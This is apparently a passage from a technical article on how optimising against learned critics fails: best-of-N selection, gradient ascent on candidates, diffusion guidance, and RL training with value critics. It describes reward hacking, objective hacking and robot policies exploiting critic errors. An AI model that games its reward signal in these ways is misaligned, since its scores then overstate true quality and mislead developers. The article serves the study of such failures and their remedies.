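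Nearly all of this is generation loss. The system measured every pipeline it tried and kept the best one, so a bad recommendation could only use up one of the eight tests, not replace a good result. The Adult figure is also less reliable than it looks, because the eight runs may have been nearly identical. The critic's output was deterministic, and none of its answers on that dataset needed the random fallback for unusable replies.

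Du and colleagues then tried other critics on six of the datasets:

| Critic | Datasets below random search | Largest loss | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 5 of 6 | 0.245 | 0.006 |
| Ministral-3B (2025) | 3 of 4 | 0.210 | under 0.001 |
| Ministral-8B (2025) | 4 of 6 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Ministral-14B | 3 of 6 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 of 6 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 of 6 | 0.031 | 0.006 |
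| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 of 6 | 0.001 | 0.006 |

Stronger critics mostly avoided the large losses, but a critic's size alone did not reliably predict how well it would do. The small differences mean little, because random search's average on one dataset, Electricity, was 0.9411 over eight runs and 0.9465 over thirty, a gap as large as most of the gains. The researchers also chose the six datasets partly because the first critic had done badly on them, which biases the comparison in favor of the other critics.

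In a longer search, with 20 tests among 250 pipelines, the first critic's loss on Adult disappeared and its loss on another dataset fell from 0.080 to 0.004. The numbers of tests and pipelines had both changed, so either could be the reason. A separate simulation suggests that extra pipelines alone don't help. A deliberately harmful critic did more damage among 250 pipelines than among 96 on all five datasets tried, with 16 tests in each case.

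### Why directional errors cost more than random ones

Du and colleagues started with a reliable search policy and replaced some or all of its choices, to separate the effect of how often errors occur from the effect of what kind they are. Replacing every choice with a random one lowered AUC by at most 0.005, while always choosing the worst untried pipeline lowered it by between 0.019 and 0.093.

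A random error does little harm because it turns that round into random search, which has a fair chance of finding something good. If every choice is random, the result equals the no-critic baseline. The search does worse than that baseline only if the critic steers it away from good pipelines.

Even then, the search can get close to the best result with many bad rounds, because it needs only one to three good ones. If one is enough and each round has a 60% chance of being bad, all eight rounds are bad less than 2% of the time. If the chance is 90%, all eight are bad 43% of the time. In the experiment, the loss first exceeded 0.01 when 60% to 90% of choices were the worst available, except on one dataset, where it took 100%.

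A simple model combines good and bad advice. In a share $q$ of rounds, the critic's choice is as good as the best of $\ell$ random pipelines. In a share $b$, the choice is useless, and in the rest it is random. Eight rounds are then worth an average of $8\,(1 + q(\ell-1) - b)$ random tests, so the critic can help only if

$$q(\ell-1) > b.$$

Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee a benefit. With $q = b = 0.3$ and $\ell = 3$, the critic's eight rounds are worth 10.4 random tests on average. But if half of all pipelines are equally good and the rest worthless, a round with the critic finds a good one 46% of the time, compared with 50% for a random round. This is because the extra tests come in clusters, and finding a second good pipeline is no better than finding one.

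Llama-3.1-8B's errors were systematic. In one recorded search on Adult, the model's first-round pipeline used a method called LightGBM and had an AUC of 0.930. The model praised LightGBM in every later round but moved to other methods, and its last choice had an AUC of 0.651. This did little harm because the system kept the first result. The same critic did no detectable harm when it chose settings for credit scoring or text classification, and it helped slightly with document retrieval. Du and colleagues suspect that its assumptions about which methods work well happened to be wrong for the original task, but they didn't test this directly.

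They also simulated a consistently harmful critic in four kinds of search. The average loss over 12 datasets was 0.018 AUC for a search that followed one line of proposals, 0.010 for several agents that pooled their results and 0.008 for tree search. Each of these three lost more than 0.002 on nine datasets. A search that tried several pipelines in parallel each round lost only 0.0004 on average, and more than 0.002 on just one dataset, because the critic's bad choice was only one of several. Tree search can leave a bad branch, but only after using some of its tests there.

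## What happens when candidates are optimised directly against the critic?

Best-of-N and step-by-step search only deliver solutions that the generator itself proposes. If a candidate is a list of numbers, such as a robot's motor commands or the composition of an alloy, a system can also change the numbers to raise the score. The usual method is gradient ascent, which starts from a candidate $x_0$ and repeats

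$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \eta\,\nabla \hat r(x_k).$$

The gradient $\nabla\hat r$ points in the direction that raises the score fastest, and $\eta$ sets the step size. After enough steps, the candidate may be one the generator would almost never produce, so a low average error over the base distribution no longer limits the loss.

### A tiny error with a steep slope

The score is the true return plus the critic error $e$, so its gradient also has two parts:

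$$\nabla\hat r(x) = \nabla r(x) + \nabla e(x).$$

The gradient of the critic's score is the gradient of the candidate's true quality plus the gradient of the critic's error. Following the quality gradient improves the candidate, while following the error gradient only makes the critic overrate it more. The error gradient can be large even when the error is tiny, because it depends on how quickly the error changes from one candidate to the next.

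Suppose a candidate is a single number $x$ between 0 and 1, with true return $0.5x$, and the critic's score is $0.5x + 0.001\sin(1000x)$. The error never exceeds 0.001, so picking the highest scorer from any pool loses at most 0.002. But the slope of the score is $0.5 + \cos(1000x)$, which is negative over about a third of the range. Gradient ascent in very small steps from $x = 0$ stops at the first ripple, near $x = 0.002$, and loses almost all of the available return of 0.5. (Larger steps could jump over the ripples, so the loss also depends on the optimiser.)

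When candidates have more than one dimension, the critic's error can also move them away from the training data. Suppose the true return is $x - z^2$, every candidate in the training data has $z = 0$, and the critic has learned $x + 0.5z$, which is exactly right on all the training data. Gradient ascent on the critic's score from the origin increases $z$ by half a unit for every unit of $x$. The true return peaks at 1 when $x = 2$ and falls back to 0 when $x = 4$, where the critic's score is 5.

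To bound the loss, one therefore has to limit the error in the gradient. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, do this for concave true returns, which have no separate local peaks for a search to get stuck on. Suppose the critic's gradient is within $\zeta$ of the true one at every point the search visits, the true gradient is never larger than $G$, and no two allowed candidates are further apart than $D$. After $T$ steps of a suitable size, the average of the visited points loses at most

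$$\frac{(G+\zeta)D}{\sqrt T} + \zeta D.$$

The proof uses concavity, which gives $r(x^\star) - r(x_t) \le \nabla r(x_t)\cdot(x^\star - x_t)$ for the best candidate $x^\star$. Replacing the true gradient with the critic's adds at most $\zeta D$. The remaining term is the ordinary loss from stopping after $T$ steps, which shrinks as $T$ grows. With $G = D = 1$ and $\zeta = 0.1$, the bound is 0.21 after 100 steps and 0.11 after 10,000, and it never falls below 0.10.

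In the ripple example, $\zeta$ is 1, so the limit is larger than the whole available return. In the two-dimensional example, the gradient error is 0.5 at the start and 4.5 when $x$ reaches 4. The critic only needs accurate gradients along the search path, but the path depends on the critic, so a developer can't collect data there in advance.

As with best-of-N, a critic's low average error doesn't guarantee that optimising against it will find a good solution. Qian and colleagues cite a result by Balkanski and Singer about a family of convex functions with values between 0 and 1. A learner can predict these functions well on average from a moderate number of samples, and anyone who can query them can easily minimise them. But no algorithm with only polynomially many samples can guarantee a result much closer than 0.5 to the minimum, because the samples almost never reveal the detail that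 determines where the minimum is.

### Ninety gradient steps on a robot's plan

Liu and colleagues compared ranking plans with optimising them, using the same critic for both. The critic is a world model that predicts from images where a sequence of actions will take a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. A plan's predicted error is the squared distance between its predicted endpoint and the current goal, in the model's internal representation of images. An existing planner, H-JEPA, starts from random action sequences and takes up to 90 gradient steps to reduce this kind of predicted distance.

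Liu and colleagues carried out the plans in the simulator at 720 saved situations and measured the executed error, the distance that remained. Almost all the improvement came in the first ten steps, when this error fell from 25.3 to 23.0. It was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling throughout, and optimism, the executed error minus the predicted error, nearly doubled from 8.6 to 16.7.

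A second test compared plans from three sources in each of 300 saved situations. Eight plans came from separate gradient searches, eight were recordings of what the robot had done from similar positions, and eight came from a generator that proposes plans for a requested goal. Liu and colleagues had trained the generator on recorded movements, each labelled with the place it led to. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means that the model ordered the plans perfectly, and picking at random from eight plans would find the best one 12.5% of the time.

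| Source of plans | Rank correlation | Model picked the best plan | Executed error of its pick | Average optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12.0% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recordings | 0.41 | 27.0% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Trained generator | 0.28 | 22.0% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

The model could rank plans from the other two sources, but it ranked the results of gradient search no better than chance. This is probably because every search had already lowered the predicted error, so the remaining differences between scores mostly reflected the model's mistakes. The model ranked the recordings best, but its picks from them ended furthest from the goal, because nobody had chosen the recordings with that goal in mind and a good ranking can't make up for a large generation loss.

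On the original 720 situations, Liu and colleagues then used the model to choose among 100 plans from the trained generator, without any gradient steps. The executed error was 20.2, lower than gradient search achieved at any step count they tested. The two methods also started from different plans, so this result doesn't show that gradients are useless.

In fact, a few gradient steps helped when they started from the generator's plans. Liu and colleagues' planner, CriticJEPA, can improve each plan $a$ by minimising

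$$C(a) + \frac{0.1}{d}\,\lVert a - a_{\text{prop}}\rVert^2,$$

where $C$ is the cost the model predicts, $a_{\text{prop}}$ is the generator's original plan and $d$ is the number of values in it. The second term is an *anchor* that penalises moving away from the original. After a few such steps on every plan, the system picks the one with the lowest $C$, ignoring the anchor.

| Planner | Mazes solved | Computation per attempt (trillion operations) |
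|---|---|---|
| H-JEPA, up to 90 gradient steps | 67.6% | 131.0 |
| One plan from the generator | 44.7% | 0.25 |
| CriticJEPA, no gradient steps | 78.7% | 1.62 |
| CriticJEPA, five anchored steps | 89.1% | 5.11 |

These are averages over three separately trained world models. For one of them, Liu and colleagues varied only the number of anchored steps, with 150 attempts per setting. Success rose from 84.0% with no steps to 94.7% with two, then fell to 91.3% with 10 and 90.7% with 20. The rise was 16 attempts and the later fall only six, so the fall may be due to chance. On one version of a cube-moving task, CriticJEPA succeeded on every attempt without gradient steps but on only 92.0% with five steps and a smaller pool.

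### Designing from old measurements

A chemist looking for a better superconductor may have thousands of past measurements but no way to test new materials during the search. In *offline design*, the system fits a critic to those measurements, searches for designs that maximise the critic's score and sends them to the laboratory. Researchers use the same approach for proteins, DNA sequences and robot bodies.

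Gradient ascent can fail badly here, for the same reason as in the two-dimensional example. Workable designs often occupy a thin slice of the possible combinations of numbers, and the data contain little or nothing from outside it. In *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) call this failure "objective hacking", meaning that the search exploits the critic's mistakes in regions without data.

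An influential remedy came from Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*. Their idea was to find the designs that gradient ascent would reach and train the critic to score them lower. The critic minimises

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\left[(\hat r(x)-y)^2\right] + \alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[\hat r(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D}[\hat r(x)]\right).$$

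The first term is the usual squared error on the recorded designs $\mathcal D$ and their measurements $y$. The distribution $\mu$ consists of the designs reached by 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current critic, starting from recorded designs. The second term lowers the critic's scores for those designs and raises its scores for the recorded ones, which keeps it from underrating everything. If $\alpha$ is too small, the critic still overrates unfamiliar designs, and if it is too large, the search stays too close to the recorded designs. After training, the system takes 50 steps from the best recorded design, so it searches no further than the critic was trained to handle.

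Trabucco and colleagues prove that, for a large enough $\alpha$ and under an idealised model of neural-network training, the average score of the designs in $\mu$ is at most their average true return. If the critic is also accurate on the recorded designs, then

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x_{50})] \ge \mathbb{E}[\hat r(x_{50})] \ge \mathbb{E}[\hat r(x_0)] \approx \mathbb{E}[r(x_0)],$$

where the middle inequality holds because gradient ascent raises the score. On average, then, the search does no harm. But this is an average over many starting designs, not a promise about any particular one, and it doesn't limit how far the result falls short of the best achievable design.

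In the 2021 tests, this method had the highest average score over seven tasks, at 0.985 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.750 for plain gradient ascent. It was also less sensitive to the number of steps, which matters because nobody can measure the true return during an offline search to know when to stop.

### What newer benchmarks show

Qian and colleagues compared 25 methods on five tasks from the same benchmark, Design-Bench. In Ant and D'Kitty, each design is a robot body described by 60 and 56 numbers respectively. In Superconductor, it is a material described by 86 numbers. In the TF-Bind tasks, the goal is to find DNA sequences of eight or ten letters that bind strongly to a certain protein. Each method submits 128 designs, and the benchmark reports the true return of the best one, on a scale where 1 is the return of the best design in a larger hidden dataset.

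The table includes two newer methods. MATCH-OPT trains the critic to have accurate gradients along paths between recorded designs. UGTL, which Qian and colleagues developed, builds paths from poor recorded designs to good ones, trains a diffusion model on these paths and uses the model to extend them.

| Method | Ant | D'Kitty | Superconductor | TF-Bind-8 | TF-Bind-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best recorded design | 0.565 | 0.884 | 0.400 | 0.439 | 0.467 |
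| Plain gradient ascent | 0.273 | 0.853 | 0.510 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
| Conservative model | 0.916 | 0.949 | 0.460 | 0.953 | 0.644 |
| MATCH-OPT | 0.933 | 0.952 | 0.504 | 0.824 | 0.655 |
| UGTL | 0.958 | 0.955 | 0.535 | 0.956 | 0.674 |

On Ant, the best of the 128 designs from plain gradient ascent was less than half as good as one already in the data. Averaging the scores of several critics raised the result only to 0.306. On Superconductor, plain ascent beat the conservative model, and on the DNA tasks the two were about equal. One likely reason for the good results on TF-Bind-8 is that every eight-letter sequence is a valid design and the data contain about half of the 65,536 possible sequences.

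*Regulatory DNA sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found that plain gradient ascent produced good DNA sequences, even though the critic's predictions kept rising without a matching rise in the true measure. The paper suggests that the nature of these sequences, or how its data were split, may explain this, but leaves the question open.

The benchmark tests all 128 designs and keeps only the best, so the other 127 can be worthless without affecting the result. On Superconductor, the "true" return is a fitted model's prediction, so a high score doesn't establish that the material would work. UGTL had the best average rank among the 25 methods, 3.1, but its developers ran the comparison.

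Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, relate the difficulty of a task to its distance from the data. They define the ranking error as the chance that the critic scores a near-optimal design no higher than a clearly worse one. Their upper bound on this error includes the term

$$L\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho_\varepsilon}\left[\operatorname{dist}(x,\mathcal M)\right],$$

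where $\rho_\varepsilon$ is the distribution of near-optimal designs, $\mathcal M$ is the region that the data cover, and $L$ limits how quickly the training loss can change between nearby designs. More measurements from the same region don't reduce this term.

Lyu and colleagues describe this as an intrinsic limit of offline design, although an upper bound alone can't prove that every method must fail. Their experiment does support the trend. When they trained critics on the worst 60% of designs for a simple test function, the ranking error grew with distance from the data for all three training methods. They also point out that a critic that ranks designs correctly overall may still mislead a gradient search if its score isn't smooth, as in the ripple example.

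Their own method trains the critic mainly to rank the top fifth of recorded designs above the rest. It scored 0.941 on Ant and 0.988 on TF-Bind-8, and had the best average rank among the seven methods they compared.

### Guiding a diffusion model

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps to produce an image, a molecule or a robot plan. *Reward guidance* adds a push towards higher scores at each step. The aim is usually to sample from the same kind of target as in the previous section, the base distribution reweighted by $e^{\lambda r(x)}$, where a larger $\lambda$ means stronger guidance. The right push at a half-finished sample $x_t$ is proportional to the gradient of the log of its value, $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda r(X)} \mid x_t]$, where $X$ is a random finished sample the model might produce from $x_t$.

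Most systems estimate this value from a few finished samples, or just one. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, show that this shortcut makes guidance overshoot even if the reward itself is exact. In their simplest case, the unguided samples follow a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$ and the reward is $-(x-a)^2$, which is highest at $a$. The results depend only on $s = \lambda\sigma^2$:

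| Guidance | Method | Distance the mean moves towards $a$ | Variance that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s = 0.5$ | Exact | 50% | 50% |
| $s = 0.5$ | One-sample estimate | 72% | 37% |
| $s = 1$ | Exact | 67% | 33% |
| $s = 1$ | One-sample estimate | 108% | 14% |
| $s = 2$ | Exact | 80% | 20% |
| $s = 2$ | One-sample estimate | 128% | 2% |

Dandapanthula and Boffi call this reward hacking, but at $s = 1$ the one-sample version has the higher average reward. Its samples are less varied and less similar to the original data. At $s = 2$ its average reward is also lower if $a$ is more than about 2.2 standard deviations from the original mean. A learned critic adds a further danger, because it is more likely to overrate samples that move further from the data.

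Averaging over more samples helps very slowly. With $k$ samples, the result can differ from the one-sample result by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\log k}$. Dandapanthula and Boffi instead weaken the guidance while the finished sample is still uncertain, replacing $\lambda$ with

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lambda}{1+2\lambda\sigma_{1|t}^2},$$

where $\sigma_{1|t}^2$ is the variance of the finished sample given the current one. At $s = 1$ the guidance starts at a third of its full strength and reaches full strength at the end. This correction is exact for normal distributions with equal variance in every direction and adds no computation. For real images, the developer has to tune $\sigma$.

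Gradients also can't guide samples to a distant group of better solutions. Suppose the samples form two equal, well-separated clusters, with a reward of 0 on one side of the midpoint and $-R$ on the other. The reward is flat almost everywhere, so estimated gradients don't move the samples, and half end up on the lower-reward side. Picking the best of five samples gives one on the higher-reward side 97% of the time.

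*Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025) proves that its form of guidance raises the average of the reward it uses. If that reward is a learned critic's score, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the true return rises too. Strong guidance can also amplify the diffusion model's own errors. *What does guidance do?* (2024) shows in a simple setting that strong enough guidance pushes samples outside the range of the real data, no matter how small those errors are.

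A bound on the true return comes from Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion*. Their system fits a critic to a small labelled dataset, uses it to score a large unlabelled one, and trains a diffusion model to generate samples with a requested score $a$. Asking for a higher $a$ is like using stronger guidance. The theorem assumes that the data follow a normal distribution on a flat subspace with $d$ dimensions, and that the true return is linear within the subspace and drops outside it. The shortfall then satisfies

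$$a - \mathbb{E}[r(x)] \;\le\; \mathcal E_{\text{critic}} + \mathcal E_{\text{inside}} + \mathcal E_{\text{outside}}.$$

The first term comes from the critic's error. It shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of labelled examples and, when $a$ is large, grows at most in proportion to $a$. The second term comes from the diffusion model's errors within the subspace. In a special case that Yuan and colleagues work out, it grows in proportion to $a$ when $a$ is below $d$ and to $a^2$ when $a$ is above $d$. It shrinks only in inverse proportion to the sixth root of the amount of unlabelled data, so halving it takes 64 times as much data. The third term is the penalty for samples that leave the subspace.

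The guaranteed return is the request $a$ minus these errors. Since the errors eventually grow like $a^2$, increasing $a$ raises the guarantee at first and then lowers it. In a simulation with a 16-dimensional subspace of a 64-dimensional space, the actual return also followed the request closely at low values, then fell as $a$ increased further. Yuan and colleagues attribute the fall to samples leaving the subspace and to the growing distance from the training data.

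One experiment guided Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with a critic trained on small labelled photographs. The true return was the output of another network, which happened to give colourful scenes higher scores. As the requested score rose, the critic's predictions rose too, but the gap between predicted and true return widened. The images became more vivid, and their quality visibly declined when the requested score was high.

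## What happens when the generator is trained on the critic's scores?

Training changes the generator, whereas gradient ascent on a candidate changes only that candidate. In a typical round, the generator writes several solutions, the critic scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. After many rounds, most of the generator's solutions may be of kinds that were rare or missing in the critic's training data.

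### Three parts of the return lost

As before, $J(\pi)$ is the average true return of a distribution of solutions. Let $\hat J(\pi)$ be its average critic score, $\hat\pi$ the trained generator and $\pi^\star$ the policy to compare it with. Then

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{J(\pi^\star) - \hat J(\pi^\star)}_{\text{critic error on the comparison}} + \underbrace{\hat J(\pi^\star) - \hat J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{imperfect optimisation}} + \underbrace{\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{critic error on own outputs}}.$$

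The fixed-pool argument also applies here, with averages in place of single scores. If the critic stays fixed, training doesn't change the first part, the amount by which the critic underrates the comparison policy. The optimisation part shrinks as the generator's average score rises, and becomes negative once that average exceeds the comparison policy's. The last part, the amount by which the critic overrates the generator's own solutions, can grow throughout training.

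The earlier Cauchy–Schwarz argument bounds the last part by $\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}\varepsilon^2}$, where $\varepsilon^2$ is the critic's mean squared error over its training data and $C^{\hat\pi}$ measures how far the generator has moved from that data. Best-of-N keeps $C^{\hat\pi}$ below N, but training the generator on the critic's scores puts no such limit on it.

The example of the critic that overrated one rare answer shows how the parts change. The generator wrote a good answer, which the critic scored 0.978, 10% of the time, and a flawed answer, which the critic scored 1, 0.005% of the time. Suppose training maximises the average score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the base distribution. With perfect optimisation, it multiplies each answer's base probability by $e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. The comparison policy always gives the good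 answer, so the first part is 0.022 for every $\beta$.

| Strength $1/\beta$ | Share of flawed answers | Imperfect optimisation | Error on own outputs | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005% | 0.880 | −0.002 | 0.900 |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.062 | −0.020 | 0.064 |
| 10 | 0.06% | 0.000 | −0.021 | 0.001 |
| 345 | 50% | −0.011 | 0.486 | 0.497 |
| 1,000 | 100% | −0.022 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Raising the strength from 10 to 345 raises the coverage coefficient from about 10 to about 4,900 and the limit on the last part from 0.03 to 0.70. The average score barely changes, from 0.978 to 0.989, while the return falls by half. The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning rise and fall in a similar way.

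The last part stays small if the developer can keep refitting the critic on the current generator's outputs. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, analyse a method that starts attempts from the opening of a known correct solution. In each of $T$ rounds, it collects $N$ fresh completions with their true rewards, refits the critic and updates the generator. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the return lost is at most of order

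$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_0)}{T}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(T|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original generator, $\mu$ is a policy that writes the known solutions, and $\mathcal F$ is the set of functions the critic can represent. The first term comes from optimisation and the second from fitting the critic. No coverage factor multiplies the second term, because the method trains and uses the critic on the same starting points. The guarantee needs correct solutions to start from and a critic that can represent the true values. It also needs true rewards for every round, which rules out the many cases where the critic exists because nobody can check the solutions.

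### A critic that learns from its own maximum

Value critics often learn partly from their own scores. In *Q-learning*, a standard method, the critic's new score for action $a$ in state $s$ moves towards

$$R(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a'),$$

the immediate reward plus the discounted score of the best-looking action in the next state $s'$. The maximum tends to pick an action that the critic overrates, just as the winner of a pool tends to disappoint.

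Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the size of this bias. Suppose $n$ actions are equally good and the critic's errors on them are independent and uniform between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The largest of $n$ uniform draws between 0 and 1 averages $n/(n+1)$. Stretching the interval to run from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ turns this into $2\varepsilon n/(n+1) - \varepsilon$, so the average bias of the update is

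$$\gamma\,\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}.$$

With ten actions, errors within 0.1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, this is $0.99 \times 0.1 \times 9/11$, or about 0.08. If one action is better than all the others by more than $2\varepsilon$, the critic always ranks it first, so there is no bias. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected a large bias in navigation, where many movements are about equally useful, and a small one in games with few good moves.

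The bias builds up when the critic learns from scores that are already too high. For example, a room where all ten actions earn nothing and lead back to the same room has a true value of zero. If the critic makes fresh errors in every round of training, each round shrinks the existing bias by 1% and adds 0.081. The average bias is 0.77 after 10 rounds and 5.1 after 100, and it approaches 8.1.

The agent would still choose correctly if every state had the same bias, but rooms with many equal actions gain more bias than places with one obvious action. Suppose the agent stands outside the room and can either go in or take a reward of 1 and stop. After 14 rounds, the critic on average scores the room above 1, so an agent that follows the critic goes in and earns nothing.

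On long tasks, even small errors of this kind can make learning fail. If the only reward is 1 at the goal, neighbouring states on the way there have nearly equal values, so a small bias can make the one further from the goal look better. Thrun and Schwartz derived how accurate the critic must be to avoid this. With ten actions and a path of 100 steps, they expect learning to fail if $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.0046, whatever the discount factor. In their simulated robot task, learning failed completely at $\gamma = 0.98$, even with the critic that worked best at lower discount factors. One of the weaker critics often overrated actions by 10 or more, although no true value could exceed 1.

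The effect doesn't depend on the independent, uniform errors that their formula assumes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved that if $n$ actions are equally good and the errors on them sum to zero with mean square $C$, the highest score is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(n-1)}$. They also tested DQN, a Q-learning system whose critic is a neural network, on Atari games. Its critic consistently overestimated how well the agent would play, sometimes hugely. In two games where the overestimation was extreme, the agent's game scores dropped when the overestimation began.

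### Choosing with one critic and scoring with another

Separate critics for choosing and scoring an action reduce the bias. This *double estimator* comes from van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*. One critic picks the best-looking action, and the training target uses a second critic's score for it:

$$R(s,a) + \gamma\,\hat Q_2\big(s',\ \arg\max_{a'}\hat Q_1(s',a')\big).$$

The first critic still tends to pick actions that it overrates. If the second critic's errors are independent of the first's, they average zero on the chosen action. In the room with ten equal actions, the bias of 0.081 disappears, so it no longer accumulates.

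When the actions differ in value, the double estimator can be too low. Suppose one action is worth 0.1 more than the other, and both critics have errors within 0.1. The first critic scores the worse action higher one time in eight, so the second critic's score for the chosen action averages 0.0125 below the value of the best action. A single critic's maximum would be only 0.004 too high, before discounting. The double estimator therefore helps most when several actions are close in value, because the ordinary maximum overestimates most then.

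DQN already keeps an older copy of its critic to stabilise training. Van Hasselt and colleagues used this copy as the second critic, which added almost no computation. The two aren't independent, so some bias can remain, but the critic's scores came much closer to the returns the agent achieved. The agent also played several games much better, which is good evidence that overestimation had been hurting the policy as well as making the scores misleading.

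### Training from a fixed dataset

An agent that keeps acting is partly protected against overestimation, because it tries the actions it overrates and observes the results. In *offline* training, the critic learns only from recorded experience, but the maximum in the update still covers every possible action, including those never recorded in that state. The scores of these unrecorded actions depend on how the network generalises, and the resulting mistakes are called *extrapolation error*.

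In the room example, suppose the dataset covers only nine of the ten actions. The critic fits those nine perfectly but always scores the tenth 0.1 higher. Each update now sets the nine scores to 0.99 times the tenth action's score, and the bias climbs towards 9.9. An agent able to act would try the tenth action, find that it also leads back to the room, and add that to its data. The gap would close, and the bias would then shrink by 1% per round. With a fixed dataset, more training only spreads the error. The double estimator may not help either, because a second critic trained on the same records may extrapolate in the same way.

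Van Hasselt and colleagues illustrated the underlying problem by fitting curves to exact values at a few sampled states. A curve flexible enough to pass through every sample had larger errors between the samples than a less flexible one, which led to more overestimation. A critic can therefore fit the recorded data closely and still overestimate values elsewhere. One response is to train the critic conservatively, as in offline design.

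### Robot policies that exploit their critics

A flexible generator can move quickly towards whatever its critic overrates. *OGPO* (Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2026) trains robot policies that, much like image generators, turn random noise into a short sequence of movements over several steps. For a situation the robot has already met, OGPO generates a group of movement sequences and scores each with several critics. It then makes the sequences that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. This doesn't require running the robot, so OGPO can learn a lot from each real attempt.

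The basic version often learned to hurry. The robot lost one point for every step until it finished these simulated tasks. On ToolHang, a precise assembly task, successful attempts quickly became shorter while the success rate swung up and down. On Transport, a long task for two robot arms, the success rate levelled off early. Patil and colleagues attribute this to over-exploitation of the critic, but the reward also favours speed, so critic error may not explain all of it.

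On Square, an insertion task, the policy learned well when the critic received the exact positions of the objects, even if the policy had only camera images. When the critic had only images, training failed whether the policy received images or exact positions. Patil and colleagues suggest that critics learn less accurately from images and are therefore easier to exploit.

They then tested several changes:

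| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Also imitate the robot's own successful attempts | Faster learning and higher final success, but not enough with images |
| Update only where all critics agree | Much smaller drop at the start of training, and stable learning from images |
| Average the critic's training target over several next actions | Some improvement, but image-based critics stayed too easy to exploit |
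| Pick the best of N sequences with the critic when acting | Small gain, sometimes with larger swings |
| Follow the critic's gradient back through every generation step | Training often failed badly |

The agreement rule uses a sequence only if every critic scores it above the group's average or every critic scores it below. It then applies the smallest of the critics' differences from the average. One critic's error can't push the policy in the wrong direction unless all the other critics share it.

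Best-of-N probably added little because training had already made high-scoring movements common, so picking again with a similar critic added almost no new information. The result in the last row may be due to errors in the critic's gradients, as in the ripple example, or to gradients growing out of control as they pass through many generation steps.

### A floor that more training doesn't remove

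In OGPO, the critic's score is the whole training signal for a generated movement. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a common way to train language models, can also use the rewards that followed an action. A setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 controls how much the update relies on these rewards rather than on the critic's predictions. At $\lambda = 1$, the update compares the total reward after an action with the critic's prediction for the state before it. That prediction is the same whichever action the generator takes, so its error averages out. At lower $\lambda$, the critic's predictions for later states replace part of the observed reward, and errors in them can favour the wrong action.

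Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, bound the average squared gradient of the true return during training. A gradient of zero means that small changes to the generator no longer improve the return to first order. Their main theorem assumes that the critic can represent the true values exactly. An extension drops this assumption. If even the best-fitting critic has errors of up to $\varepsilon$, the bound contains the term

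$$\frac{32\,G^2 c_\lambda^2\,\varepsilon^2}{1-\rho}, \qquad c_\lambda = \gamma(1-\lambda)\sum_{j=0}^{H-2}(\gamma\lambda)^j.$$

Here $G$ is an upper bound on how fast the log-probability of an action changes with the generator's parameters. The quantity $\rho$, which must be below 1, measures how much the generator and critic amplify each other's errors as both change. More training rounds don't shrink this term.

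This term disappears at $\lambda = 1$, but on long tasks $\lambda$ has to be very close to 1 before the term falls much. With 200 steps and no discounting, $c_\lambda^2$ is almost exactly 1 at $\lambda = 0.95$, 0.75 at $\lambda = 0.99$ and 0.03 at $\lambda = 0.999$. Developers use lower values because a higher $\lambda$ relies more on observed rewards, which usually makes each update noisier. Other terms, from reusing old data and from PPO's limits on each update, remain even at $\lambda = 1$.

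This is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that real training runs stop improving at such a floor. A small gradient also doesn't guarantee a small loss of return, since the generator may be at a poor local optimum. *Policy-Aware Model Learning for Policy Gradient Methods* (Abachi, Ghavamzadeh and Farahmand, 2021) does connect gradient error to the quality of the final policy, for training inside a learned simulator.

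Critic accuracy alone can be a misleading measure of a training run. In one of Su and colleagues' small experiments, on an eight-step task, a slow-learning critic was less accurate than a fast-learning one, but the generator trained with it finished with a slightly higher return, by 0.018 out of about 6. PPO's limit on large updates, called clipping, lowered the return on this task, and it affected 3.6% of the updates with the slow critic and 5.1% with the fast one.

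### Why a better generator can make its critic look worse

Developers may respond to these problems by testing the critic on the generator's latest outputs and retraining it when its accuracy drops. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows how this can go wrong when a critic checks only one of several requirements.

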